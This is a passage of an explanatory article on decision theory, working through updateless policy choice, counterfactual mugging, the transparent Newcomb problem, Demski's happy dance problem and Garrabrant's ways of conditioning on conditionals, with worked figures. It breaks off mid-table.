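# Choosing a policy before the observation: how decision theory conditions on what an agent would do

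## What does it mean to choose a policy before the observation arrives?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will follow from its choice. An agent is anything that has options and preferences about outcomes, such as a person, a firm or a machine. Often it learns something before it acts, as when a doctor reads a test result before prescribing or a card player looks at her hand before betting. The agent can wait for this information and then pick the best action given what it has learned, or it can plan beforehand what it would do in response to each thing it might learn, and later carry out the part of the plan that applies.

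The two methods usually lead to the same behaviour, but philosophers and computer scientists have found cases where they differ. In some of these cases, the agent that sticks to its advance plan ends up richer on average. This has led some researchers to propose that a rational agent should judge whole plans by their expected utility. To judge a plan, the agent has to suppose that it follows the plan, including the parts that deal with information it will never receive, and it is hard to say what supposing this means.

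### Observations, actions and policies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when she thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. Her utilities, numbers that measure how much she values each outcome, are 5 for staying dry with an umbrella to carry, 0 for getting wet, and 10 for staying dry with her hands free. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability supposing she takes that action. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since she stays dry whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

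Now suppose she looks out of the window first. What she sees is an observation, meaning any information an agent receives before it acts. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) count the agent's memories as part of the observation, so the same view with different memories is a different observation. A policy is a function that gives an action for every observation the agent might receive. A policy-point is a single entry in a policy, one observation paired with one action.

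The walker has two possible observations and two actions, which makes four policies. Always taking the umbrella is still worth 5, and always leaving it is still worth 4. Taking it in rain and leaving it in sun is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. Doing the reverse is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2. If an agent has the same number of actions available after every observation, the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of observations. Two actions and twenty observations make 2²⁰ policies, a little over a million.

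The probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 are the walker's prior, which she holds before she looks. Conditioning is the standard way to revise a prior. The agent supposes that some statement is true, rules out every possibility in which it is false, and scales up the remaining probabilities so they total one again. In symbols, the probability of A given B is P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Suppose the walker divides her 0.6 for rain into 0.2 for a downpour and 0.4 for drizzle, and a neighbour then tells her there is no downpour. Drizzle and sun remain, at 0.4 each, and dividing by their total of 0.8 gives each a probability of 0.5.

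### Evidential and causal, updateful and updateless

The definition of expected utility contains the words "on the supposition that she takes that action", and decision theorists disagree about how to read them. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent conditions on the action as it would on any other news, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility given that news. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent considers only what the action would cause, and chooses the action with the best expected effects.

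The two theories agree in the walker's case, since carrying an umbrella is no evidence about the weather. They disagree in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An open box holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An EDT agent takes only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the box holds $1,000,000. The expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. A CDT agent takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in the closed box and taking both brings an extra $1,000 either way.

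Decision theories also disagree about what the agent should do with its observation. An updateful agent revises its prior on the observation and judges its actions by the revised probabilities, while an updateless agent keeps judging them by the prior. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) treat this choice as separate from the one between evidence and causes, so EDT and CDT each have an updateful and an updateless form. They use plain "EDT" and "CDT" for the updateful forms.

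An "updateless" agent still uses its observation to determine which entry of its policy to carry out, but it doesn't use the observation to evaluate the policy. Suppose a walker's policy is to take an umbrella if it rains and leave it at home if it's sunny. She must look out of the window to know which to do, but seeing rain doesn't change the weights by which she judges the policy. To choose as if in advance, an agent has to evaluate whole policies and also leave its observation out of the evaluation. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent that compares whole policies while conditioning on its observation will almost always behave like an agent that compares actions. If the walker conditions on seeing rain and gives sunshine a probability of zero, the sunshine entry of her policy carries no weight, so only the rain entry affects her choice.

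Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a general reason to choose a policy before the observation arrives. An updateful agent's choices after each possible observation together form a policy, so an agent that searches through all policies can always pick that one. It can also pick policies that an updateful agent would refuse to carry out after some observations. The best policy therefore does at least as well as updateful choice when both are measured by the prior. The dispute is over whether the prior is still the right measure once the agent knows more.

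### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives the sharpest example of that dispute, which Demski and colleagues retell with smaller sums. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all of this.

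Suppose that utility equals money. By the prior, an agent with the policy of paying can expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, and an agent with the policy of refusing can expect nothing, so paying is the better policy before the toss. Then the coin lands heads and Omega asks for the $10. An updateful agent now gives heads a probability of one, finds that paying costs $10 and gains nothing, and refuses. EDT and CDT both refuse for this reason. An updateless agent pays because it still evaluates policies by the prior.

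In Nesov's version, Omega asks for $100 on tails and the prize on heads is $10,000, so an agent that pays has an expected gain of $4,950. Nesov also rules out commitment in advance. An agent that knew of the game beforehand could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit a larger sum if it failed to pay. But Omega appears only after the coin has landed, so the agent has had no chance to bind itself and would pay only because of how it makes decisions.

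### The transparent Newcomb problem

In counterfactual mugging, the updateless agent pays money in return for a gain it already knows it will not get. The same conflict arises when the agent can see the gain, in a variant of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) credit to Gary Drescher in *Functional Decision Theory*. Both boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1,000, and the large box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would take only the large box after seeing that it is full.

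If the rule were to fill the large box whenever the predictor expected the agent to take one box, without specifying what the agent sees, the predictor could not follow it for some agents. For example, an agent might take both boxes when the large one is full and only the large one when it is empty. The prediction would then be wrong whether the predictor filled the box or left it empty. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* and MacDermott and colleagues both avoid this by making the prediction about the agent's response to one particular observation, which the predictor can get right whatever the box contains. Arbital's version also gives the predictor some chance of error. With a perfect predictor, an agent that saw a full box and considered taking both would have to reason about something it could see was impossible.

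The agent has two possible observations, full and empty, and two actions on each. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time about the response to a full box, the four policies have these expected values:

| On seeing the large box full | On seeing it empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Leave the small box | Take only the large box | $990,000 |
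| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only the large box | $10,010 |

Judged by the prior, a policy of leaving the small box when the large one is visibly full is worth about $979,000. But an agent that has already seen the full box gives up $1,000 by following it. CDT agents take both boxes for the same reason as before. EDT agents, who took one box when the large box was closed, now take both because they can already see the million, and leaving the $1,000 would give them no further evidence that it is there. The updateless versions of EDT and CDT both leave the small box. So on this problem, the choice depends on whether the agent updates, not on whether it reasons from evidence or causes.

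The walker gained 2 units of utility by looking out of the window, since her best policy was worth 7 if she looked and 5 if she didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, oddly, an EDT agent about to face the transparent boxes would pay to wear a blindfold, because it foresees that seeing the money will lead it to take both boxes, and that the predictor will have foreseen this too. Both EDT and CDT agents would also bind themselves in advance to leave the small box, if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an action, it is rational to act as though one had.

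Not everyone accepts that step. The more common view is that taking both boxes is rational, and some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, hold that an agent can rationally want to bind its later self and then, if it isn't bound, rationally do the opposite. Intuitions are not much help, because they can differ between cases with the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the boxes with a dying hitchhiker in a desert, whom a driver will rescue only if she predicts that the hitchhiker will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. Some philosophers who would take both boxes feel that the hitchhiker ought to pay. The dispute does not remove the need to evaluate policies, because an agent that refuses to be bound by advance plans still has to work out which policy is best if it is offered the chance to bind itself tomorrow.

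### When advance choice and later choice agree

Most decisions involve no such conflict. Economists usually treat a problem that unfolds over time as a single choice of plan made at the start. They can do this when the agent's preferences after an update respect the choices it planned beforehand, a property Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency. They write that, for an agent that maximises expected utility, this property is the main justification for revising probabilities by conditioning.

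Demski and colleagues provide the tool, which is to split the value of a policy into branches, one for each observation. Let φ be the statement that the agent follows a certain policy, let u be utility, and let o range over the possible observations. Then

E(u|φ) = Σ p(o|φ) E(u|φ,o).

The policy's expected utility is a sum over all observations. Each term is the probability of the observation times the expected utility after it arrives, both calculated assuming φ is true.

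The walker's best policy is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. If only her response to rain changes, the value falls to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The probabilities and the sunshine branch are unchanged, so the whole difference of 3 comes from the rain branch, where it equals 0.6 × (5 − 0). An updateful walker who has seen the rain compares the same 5 and 0. Multiplying both by a positive probability of rain cannot reverse their order, so the two methods must agree.

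Choosing a policy in advance and choosing an action after the observation therefore give the same answer if the choice on one observation changes neither the probabilities of the observations nor the value of the other branches. Counterfactual mugging and the transparent Newcomb problem each violate one part of this condition. In counterfactual mugging, the coin is fair whatever the agent's policy, but the response to heads determines whether the tails branch is worth $100 or nothing. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the empty-box branch is worth $1,000 to an agent that takes both boxes there, however it would respond to a full box, but that response determines whether the probability of seeing a full box is 0.01 or 0.99.

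Neither effect requires a being with Omega's powers; an opponent who understands the agent is enough. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob gets the best payoff by reporting his true belief, and he is good at reasoning about Alice. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents. What Alice would do with a low card therefore affects how much she loses with a high card, much as in counterfactual mugging.

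In a single problem, an updateless agent can act as if it had updated on some of its information but not the rest. Demski and colleagues alter counterfactual mugging so that the coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and Omega gives several demonstration tosses before the one that counts. Suppose all ten demonstrations come up heads, which puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 11/12. In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after the demonstrations it actually saw. Paying then has an expected value of (1/12) × $100 − (11/12) × $10, a loss of about 83 cents. The updateless agent pays only when the chance of heads is below 10/11, so it refuses, just as if it had updated on the ten heads. In the other version, the chance of winning the $100 on tails depends on what the agent would do after every run of demonstrations it might have seen. Its response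 to ten heads now affects its winnings in branches where the demonstrations went differently, and it pays regardless. The agent treats the final toss updatelessly in both versions, but it treats the demonstrations that way only in the second, where the branches affect one another.

### Which statement should the agent suppose?

So far φ has stood for "the agent follows this policy" as if that were an ordinary statement like "it is raining". This caused no problem in the transparent Newcomb problem, because the setup specifies the predictor's accuracy for each policy, and it is always 99 percent. MacDermott and colleagues build such numbers into their models by giving the agent's decision rule its own variable, alongside those for the prediction and the action.

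An agent that starts only with probabilities for what it will see and do has no variable for its policy. Suppose the walker gives probability 0.5 to rain with an umbrella, 0.1 to rain without one, and 0.4 to sun. She can work out from these figures how likely she is to take the umbrella if it rains. But a policy also covers what she would have done in the rain on a day that turns out sunny, and the figures don't include that. She could add a variable for her policy and assign probabilities to everything else given each policy. *The Happy Dance Problem*, a 2017 post by Abram Demski about an agent that may or may not dance on receiving a pile of money, dismisses this as cheating, because the agent could assign those probabilities only if it already knew how to condition on a policy.

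Demski's post contains three candidates for what an agent should suppose when it supposes that it follows a policy. In the umbrella example, the walker could suppose the material conditional "if it rains, I take the umbrella", read as "either it does not rain, or I take the umbrella", which is true on every sunny day. She could instead set her conditional probability of taking the umbrella, given rain, to one. Or she could suppose the observation counterfactual "if I saw rain, I would take the umbrella", which is either true or false of her whether or not it rains.

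## What goes wrong in the happy dance problem?

*The Happy Dance Problem* describes a simple case in which conditioning on a material conditional leads an agent to a bad choice. The material conditional looks like the easiest of the three candidates to use. An agent with probabilities for what it will see and do already has a probability for "either it does not rain, or I take the umbrella", so it can condition on that statement directly.

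Demski published the post in November 2017 and credits most of its ideas to Scott Garrabrant, his co-author on *Embedded Agency*. Researchers were then trying to extend updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses using its prior, to logical uncertainty. This is uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent knows but that it has not yet computed, such as a distant digit of pi. At a research retreat that summer, Demski and his colleagues realised that UDT was hard to define even for ordinary uncertainty, such as whether a pile of money will turn up.

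An agent may receive a pile of money. If it does, it can do a happy dance, but it would rather not, because dancing is embarrassing. Its utility is $0 without the money, $1,000 with the money and no dance, and $900 with the money and a dance. Its prior gives probability 0.5 to no money, 0.1 to money without a dance, and 0.4 to money with a dance. So the agent thinks that if it receives the money, it will dance with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The arithmetic is the same wherever this expectation comes from, though one may doubt that an agent that dislikes dancing could expect this of itself.

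Nothing in the story connects the dance to the arrival of the money. No predictor is watching, and nobody pays the agent for dancing. If the money comes half the time whatever the agent plans, a policy of dancing is worth 0.5 × 900 = $450 and a policy of not dancing is worth 0.5 × 1,000 = $500. The agent should decide not to dance, whether it plans in advance or waits for the money.

### Conditioning on each policy

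To evaluate dancing, the agent supposes that "no money, or dance" is true. Only money without a dance makes this statement false, so the agent rules out that outcome, which had probability 0.1, and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.9. No money now has probability 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556, and money with a dance has 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.444. The expected utility is 0.444 × 900 = $400.

To evaluate not dancing, the agent supposes "no money, or no dance". This rules out money with a dance, which had probability 0.4, so the agent divides the remaining probabilities by 0.6. The probability of no money rises to 0.833 and the probability of money without a dance rises to 0.167, so the expected utility is 0.167 × $1,000 ≈ $166.67.

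| Outcome | Utility | Prior | Supposing "no money, or dance" | Supposing "no money, or no dance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money | $0 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.833 |
| Money, dance | $900 | 0.4 | 0.444 | deleted |
| Money, no dance | $1,000 | 0.1 | deleted | 0.167 |
| Expected utility | | $460 | $400 | $166.67 |

The agent therefore plans to dance, because refusing seems to lower the probability of the money from four in nine to one in six. In the branch formula, the choice of response appears to change the probabilities of the observations, as it really does in the transparent Newcomb problem. In the happy dance problem, the change comes only from the method of calculation.

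The prior column shows the mistake without relying on any view about causes. Before it chooses, the agent expects $460. It will follow one of the two policies, so $460 should be the average of their values, weighted by how likely the agent is to follow each. The values $450 and $500 pass this test, since 0.8 × 450 + 0.2 × 500 = 460. But $400 and $166.67 are both below $460, so no weighted average of them can equal it.

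They fall short because the two statements overlap. "No money, or dance" and "no money, or no dance" are both true whenever there is no money, even though an agent can't be both one that would dance and one that wouldn't. The statements' probabilities, 0.9 and 0.6, add up to 1.5. The agent counts every outcome without money against both policies, but divides the outcomes with money between them.

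### The general rule

The same thing happens for any observation o and any action a. The supposition is "not o, or a", and it is false only when o occurs and the agent does something other than a. That has probability P(o)(1 − P(a|o)), so the supposition has probability 1 − P(o)(1 − P(a|o)). The part of it in which o occurs has probability P(o)P(a|o). Dividing the second by the first gives the new probability of the observation:

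P(o | not o, or a) = P(o)P(a|o) / (1 − P(o)(1 − P(a|o))).

The supposition keeps every case without o but only a fraction P(a|o) of the cases with o, so it multiplies the odds of o by P(a|o). In the happy dance problem, the odds of money start at 1 to 1. Supposing the dance lowers them to 0.8 to 1, and supposing no dance lowers them to 0.2 to 1. The supposition makes the observation less likely unless the agent was already certain of the observation or of its response to it, and the drop is larger when the response is less likely.

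*Conditioning on Conditionals*, which Garrabrant had posted that August, contains a case in which no response is favoured. There are two observations and two actions, and each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. Supposing that one observation implies one action rules out one combination and leaves three equally likely ones, so the probability of that observation drops from 1/2 to 1/3. The post objects that "our choice of action should not change the probability" of what the agent sees, and proposes a different way to condition that keeps the probability at 1/2.

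In Garrabrant's example both responses lower the probability of the observation by the same amount, so a comparison between them could still come out right. It comes out wrong when the agent expects one response much more than the other. Keep the probability of money at 0.5 and let h be the agent's prior chance of dancing given money. The rule then values dancing at 900h / (1 + h) and not dancing at 1,000(1 − h) / (2 − h). Setting these equal and simplifying gives

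h² + 18h − 10 = 0,

which has the solution h = √91 − 9, or about 0.54. At h = 0.5 the agent still declines to dance, by $333 to $300. Once h is above 0.54, it prefers to dance, although all that dancing ever does is cost it $100.

A prior that leans only slightly towards dancing is enough to change the choice, and a strong expectation of dancing can justify a large sacrifice. With the original prior, where h is 0.8, the agent would plan to dance even if dancing cost it $600. Getting the money and dancing would then be worth $400, so the expected value of dancing would be 0.444 × $400, or about $178, compared with $166.67 for not dancing. The threshold for h depends on how likely the money is. It is about 0.53 when the money is very unlikely and 0.64 when the money has probability 0.9, and it approaches 1 as the money becomes certain.

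### Learning a conditional and choosing a response

Philosophers knew about this fall in probability before anyone applied it to policies. *Learning From Conditionals* (Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2019) traces it to a 1983 paper by Karl Popper and David Miller. The 2019 paper is about how a person should revise her beliefs when a perfectly reliable source tells her "if A, then B". Many writers have thought it absurd that A should always become less likely, and have concluded that she shouldn't condition on the material conditional.

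One of their counterexamples concerns Harry, who sees his friend Sue buying a ski outfit. He doubts that she passed a recent exam. Then he hears that if she passed, her father will take her skiing, and he sensibly becomes more confident that she passed. Eva and colleagues reply that Harry has learned two things, the conditional and the purchase, and that conditioning on both raises the probability that she passed, under plausible assumptions about his prior. They still think A should become less likely when someone learns only that A guarantees B, because this rules out some of the ways A could have been true.

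This is a good defence for someone who is learning a fact. Suppose a reliable witness tells a bystander that the agent either got no money or danced. The bystander has ruled out one way for the money to have come, and should think the money less likely. By contrast, an agent considering a policy of dancing is considering a change in its own behaviour. One would expect that change to turn the occasions when it would have got the money and stood still into occasions when it gets the money and dances. Conditioning on the material conditional instead removes those occasions and spreads their probability over all the remaining outcomes, most of which include no money.

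In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis accused EDT of recommending an irrational policy of "managing the news", in which an agent acts to receive good signs instead of good results. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think he was right about EDT, but that his example, Newcomb's problem, doesn't prove it, since some rival theories also take one box there. The happy dance is a plainer example of managing the news, because the good sign comes with no good result. But an ordinary, updateful EDT agent holding the money does not dance, because it compares $900 with $1,000. An agent makes the mistake only if it evaluates its response by the prior and also reads that response as a material conditional.

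### Adding a variable for the policy

A modeller could instead add a policy variable, as the walker could have done. The variable would record whether the agent is a dancer, meaning that it would dance if it received the money. The modeller would then state the probability of receiving the money for dancers and for non-dancers. If both probabilities are 0.5, dancing is worth $450 and not dancing is worth $500, so the agent correctly chooses not to dance.

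But the three numbers in the agent's prior do not settle what the modeller should write down. In both versions below, the prior comes out as 0.5 for no money, 0.1 for money without a dance and 0.4 for money with one:

| | Money unrelated to policy | Money tied to policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being a dancer | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of money for a dancer | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of money for a non-dancer | 0.5 | 0.2 |
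| Value of dancing | $450 | $720 |
| Value of not dancing | $500 | $200 |

In the version on the left, the agent should not dance. In the version on the right, the agent should dance, because something like the predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem favours dancers. Both versions pass the averaging test, since each pair of values averages to $460 with the right weights. The modeller can pick the version on the left only because he already believes that the agent's policy doesn't affect the money. Demski calls this circularity cheating.

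In *The Happy Dance Problem*, Demski suspects that this trick kept researchers from noticing the difficulty for years. When a problem comes with a table of payoffs for each policy, UDT looks like a simple calculation because whoever wrote the table has done the hard part. In the comments, Demski accepts that UDT becomes well defined if the agent starts with a basic notion of its own policy and knows how that policy relates to everything else. His later formalism with colleagues makes that assumption explicitly. The agent's language has a symbol for its policy, and the agent conditions on statements about what that symbol gives for an observation.

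### Should the agent update first?

Jessica Taylor gave a different answer in 2020. She said that an agent considering a happy dance should already have updated on having the money, so it should no longer be using its prior. She was replying to Demski in a discussion of her post *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. The post looks for ways to reason about choices without assuming there are facts about what would have happened if an agent with fixed code had acted differently. One of these ways relies on material conditionals, and Demski had objected that the happy dance problem shows these are the wrong thing to suppose.

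The general rule explains why this works. If P(o) is 1, the formula gives 1 for every response, so no choice of action can lower the probability the agent gives the observation. An agent that has seen the money assigns probability 0 to "no money", so conditioning on "no money, or dance" is the same as conditioning on "dance". It compares $900 with $1,000 and doesn't dance.

Demski agreed that updating first gets around the problem, but he still took the case as evidence that the material conditional misrepresents what the agent wants to suppose. He pointed out that for an agent that has already updated, conditioning on "if I see this, I do that" is the same as conditioning on the action. The conditional therefore makes a difference only for an updateless agent, and it fails for that agent. Taylor's answer works only in cases where the agent doesn't need the conditional. It also has a drawback,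 since an agent that always updates first refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging and takes both transparent boxes. And it doesn't help an agent that must settle its response today, before it knows whether the money is coming, because that agent has no observation to update on.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter encountered the same difficulty in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), two years before Demski's post. In one of their theories, an agent conditions on its whole future policy, which they define as the set of all histories in which the agent's actions match the policy. A history without rain matches every plan for what to do if it rains, so conditioning on such a plan is conditioning on a material conditional. They ask whether such an agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rained.

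Their answer is no, because they allow only policies that the agent would still want to carry out at each later step. If it did rain, the improbable action would usually not be the best one, so the theory would not prescribe the plan. In the happy dance problem, this requirement has the same effect on the choice of action as Taylor's. Once the agent has the money, it prefers to stand still, so standing still is the only plan it can adopt.

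The requirement restricts which plans the agent may adopt, but it doesn't change the probabilities. Before the money arrives, Everitt and colleagues' agent still conditions on its plan not to dance, so it estimates the chance of money at one in six. If someone offered it $200 for its chance at the money, it would accept, because it values that chance at $166.67 when it is actually worth $500.

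## Can an agent fix its response without changing the odds of the observation?

In the happy dance problem, the agent needs to suppose a response without changing the chance of the money. Garrabrant had already proposed a way to do this in *Conditioning on Conditionals*. The agent looks for a distribution Q that makes the response certain given the observation and otherwise stays as close as possible to the prior P.

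### Measuring closeness

Garrabrant measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. For each outcome i, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, and then averages these logarithms:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i)).

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With base-2 logarithms, D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes drawn from P in a code designed for Q.

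D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) usually differ because the distribution written first supplies the weights for the average. Suppose an outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. It adds nothing to D(Q‖P), where its weight is zero, but it makes D(P‖Q) infinite, because there it has positive weight and a zero in the denominator. This happens when an agent supposes it will certainly dance, since its prior P gives 0.1 to money without a dance. D(P‖Q) is then infinite for every Q that fits the supposition. Garrabrant avoids this by making the response almost certain, finding the closest Q, and taking its limit as the remaining doubt goes to zero.

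He considers three options for an observation o and a response a:

1. Minimise D(Q‖P) with Q(a|o) equal to 1.
2. Minimise D(P‖Q) with Q(a|o) equal to x, and let x rise to 1.
3. Minimise D(P‖Q) with Q(o and not a) equal to x, and let x fall to 0.

All three agree with ordinary conditioning when the agent supposes an ordinary statement such as "it is raining". They come apart when it supposes a response to an observation. In Garrabrant's example of four equally likely combinations, one candidate for Q keeps the chance of the observation at 1/2, and another lowers it to 1/3, as the material conditional does. Their divergences from the prior, in bits, are:

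| Chance of the observation under Q | D(Q‖P), response certain | D(P‖Q), response 99 percent likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 1.165 |
| 1/3 | 0.415 | 1.250 |

The candidate that lowers the chance to 1/3 is closer when Q is written first, but the one that keeps it at 1/2 is closer when P is written first. Both figures in the right-hand column grow without limit as the response becomes more certain, but the gap between them stays at 0.085 bits.

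### Why one option leaves the observation alone

The chain rule for divergence explains the table. It splits the divergence into a part for the observations and a part for the responses:

D(P‖Q) = D(P(O)‖Q(O)) + Σ P(o) D(P(A|o)‖Q(A|o)).

P(O) is the prior over observations alone, and P(A|o) is the prior over actions given o. In option 2, the agent fixes a response probability, which affects only the second part. That part is weighted by the prior probabilities P(o), so the agent can't reduce it by changing how likely it thinks the observation is. It can make the first part zero by leaving the observation probabilities unchanged. So Q(o) = P(o) for every x below 1, and therefore also in the limit as x approaches 1.

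Option 1 reverses the two distributions, so the weights become Q(o). If the agent is certain to respond with a, its response has a divergence of log(1/P(a|o)) from the prior response. This divergence is weighted by the probability the agent gives the observation, so the agent can reduce the total by making the observation less likely. In the happy dance problem, the divergence before weighting is 0.32 bits for dancing and 2.32 bits for not dancing. Minimising the total multiplies the odds of the observation by P(a|o), just as conditioning on the material conditional does.

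Option 3 gives the same result in fewer steps. "The observation occurs and the response does not" is an ordinary statement, and the closest Q that gives it probability x scales up the probabilities of everything else in proportion. As x falls to zero, this becomes conditioning on "not o, or a". Garrabrant therefore reads option 3 as conditioning on an implication and option 2 as conditioning on a conditional. He rejects option 1 because he thinks the distribution one is looking for should usually be the second argument of the divergence.

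Conditioning on the conditional gives the right answer in the happy dance problem. To evaluate dancing, the agent moves the 0.1 probability of money without a dance to money with a dance. To evaluate not dancing, it moves the 0.4 probability of money with a dance to money without one. The probability of money stays at 0.5 in both cases, so the agent correctly values dancing at $450 and not dancing at $500. Its prior expectation that it would dance no longer affects the comparison, so it declines to dance even if it was almost sure that it would.

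### Judy Benjamin

The same calculation appears in a problem about learning a conditional, which philosophers had been arguing about for 36 years by 2017. *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) describes a Blue Army soldier, Judy Benjamin, who is lost during a war game. She gives probability 1/4 to each of four areas: Blue Headquarters, Blue Second Company, Red Headquarters and Red Second Company. An officer radios that he doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Headquarters area. Then the radio fails. The problem is to work out what probability she should now give to being in Blue territory.

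Most people answer that the probability of Blue is still 1/2, but the rule Van Fraassen was testing, which minimises D(Q‖P), raises it to about 0.53. By the chain rule, moving the conditional probability from 1/2 to 3/4 adds 0.19 bits times the probability of Red to D(Q‖P), so the minimum multiplies the odds of Red by about 0.88. Any figure other than 1/2 also adds a positive term, so almost any message of this kind makes Judy more confident that she is in friendly territory. At 7/8 the probability of Blue is 0.58, and as the figure approaches 1 it approaches 2/3. Van Fraassen joked that the danger of being in the enemy's headquarters was leading her into "wishful thinking".

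Douven and Romeijn (2011), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, defend the common answer. They use a rule from Richard Bradley called Adams conditioning, which changes the probabilities within Red territory but not the probability of Red itself. Judy then gives 1/2 to Blue, 3/8 to Red Headquarters and 1/8 to Red Second Company. They show that minimising D(P‖Q), the reverse of Van Fraassen's divergence and the one Garrabrant chose six years later, gives this result.

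Eva and colleagues give a general argument for that direction. Suppose a person's inaccuracy is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever turns out to be true. Then the distribution that minimises D(P‖Q) has the lowest expected inaccuracy under her prior, among all the distributions that fit what she has learned. This is a better reason than Garrabrant's rule of thumb about which distribution should come second, though it depends on accepting the logarithmic score.

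### What happens at certainty

The hard case is a message that gives a probability of exactly 1. A footnote in van Fraassen's paper credits Peter Williams with observing that Judy would then know she is not in Red Second Company. If she conditions on that, the probability of Blue is 2/3, so a rule that always leaves Blue at 1/2 conflicts with ordinary conditioning here. Eva and colleagues accept this consequence. They keep Blue at 1/2 for any figure below 1 but move it to 2/3 at 1, where they require Judy to condition on the material conditional. Garrabrant's options 2 and 3 also differ at this point, since one approaches certainty by raising the conditional probability toward 1 and the other by lowering the probability of the excluded case toward 0.

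Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, argue that these are different messages. They treat the officer's report as a fact about his own beliefs, and give Judy a uniform distribution over all the beliefs he might have. If she learns that his probability for Headquarters given Red is within a tiny margin of 1, her probability for Blue stays at 1/2. McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, uses the same model and calculates that her probability for Blue rises to 2/3 if she learns instead that his probability for Red Second Company is within a tiny margin of zero.

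McCutcheon doesn't think this settles the question. Under Grove and Halpern's uniform distribution, the officer is over 390 times as likely to give Blue a probability between 0.267 and 0.268 as one below 0.001, even though an officer with good evidence that Judy is in Red territory would give one below 0.001. McCutcheon thinks Judy's answer in the limiting case should lie between 1/2 and 2/3, depending on how much evidence she expects the officer to have and which messages he might have sent.

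Philosophers also disagree about whether learning a conditional should change the probability of its "if" clause. Douven and Romeijn describe Sarah, who learns that if it rains she can't have drinks at a hotel, because a wedding party has booked the indoor area. This gives her no reason to think rain is less likely. In another of their examples, Kate learns that if Henry robbed a jeweller, he also shot the jeweller. She doubts that Henry could shoot anyone, so she becomes more confident that he wasn't the robber. They conclude that no single rule suits every case and that choosing one takes judgement.

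Eva and colleagues try to keep a single rule and use judgement in choosing its constraints. When a conditional is less than certain, they let its "if" part become more likely if the person already expected the "then" part, and less likely if she expected the opposite. Günther and Trpin (2022), in *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals*, reply with a counterexample. Bob, who expects his friend Laura to perform a rain dance tomorrow, is told that she will do one if it is sunny. The proposal implies that he should become more confident of sunshine, which is absurd. Günther and Trpin also see no good reason for a separate rule for conditionals that are certain, and they regard the general problem as unsolved.

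These philosophers are discussing what to believe after hearing a conditional, and much of their argument depends on the speaker. *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) defends the rise in Judy's probability for Blue as charity, in which she assumes that the officer has left out nothing relevant. An agent comparing its own policies has no speaker to interpret, so it needn't ask why anyone told it that it would dance. It can therefore accept Garrabrant's treatment of the happy dance without taking a side on Judy's case. But it does face a version of the choice between Sarah and Kate, because in some problems its response is connected to the observation.

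### The transparent boxes

The transparent Newcomb problem is such a case. Conditioning on the conditional never changes the probability of an observation, so the agent treats the chance of seeing a full box as the same under every policy. If that chance is f, the agent expects to gain f × $1,000 by taking both boxes when the large one is full, so it takes both if f is above zero.

Suppose the agent takes both boxes if the large one is empty, and begins by thinking it equally likely that it would or wouldn't leave the small box on seeing a full one. With a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, its prior is 0.495 for a full box and leaving the small one, 0.005 for a full box and taking both, and 0.5 for an empty box. The two ways of conditioning then give these values for its response to a full box:

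| | Leave the small box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
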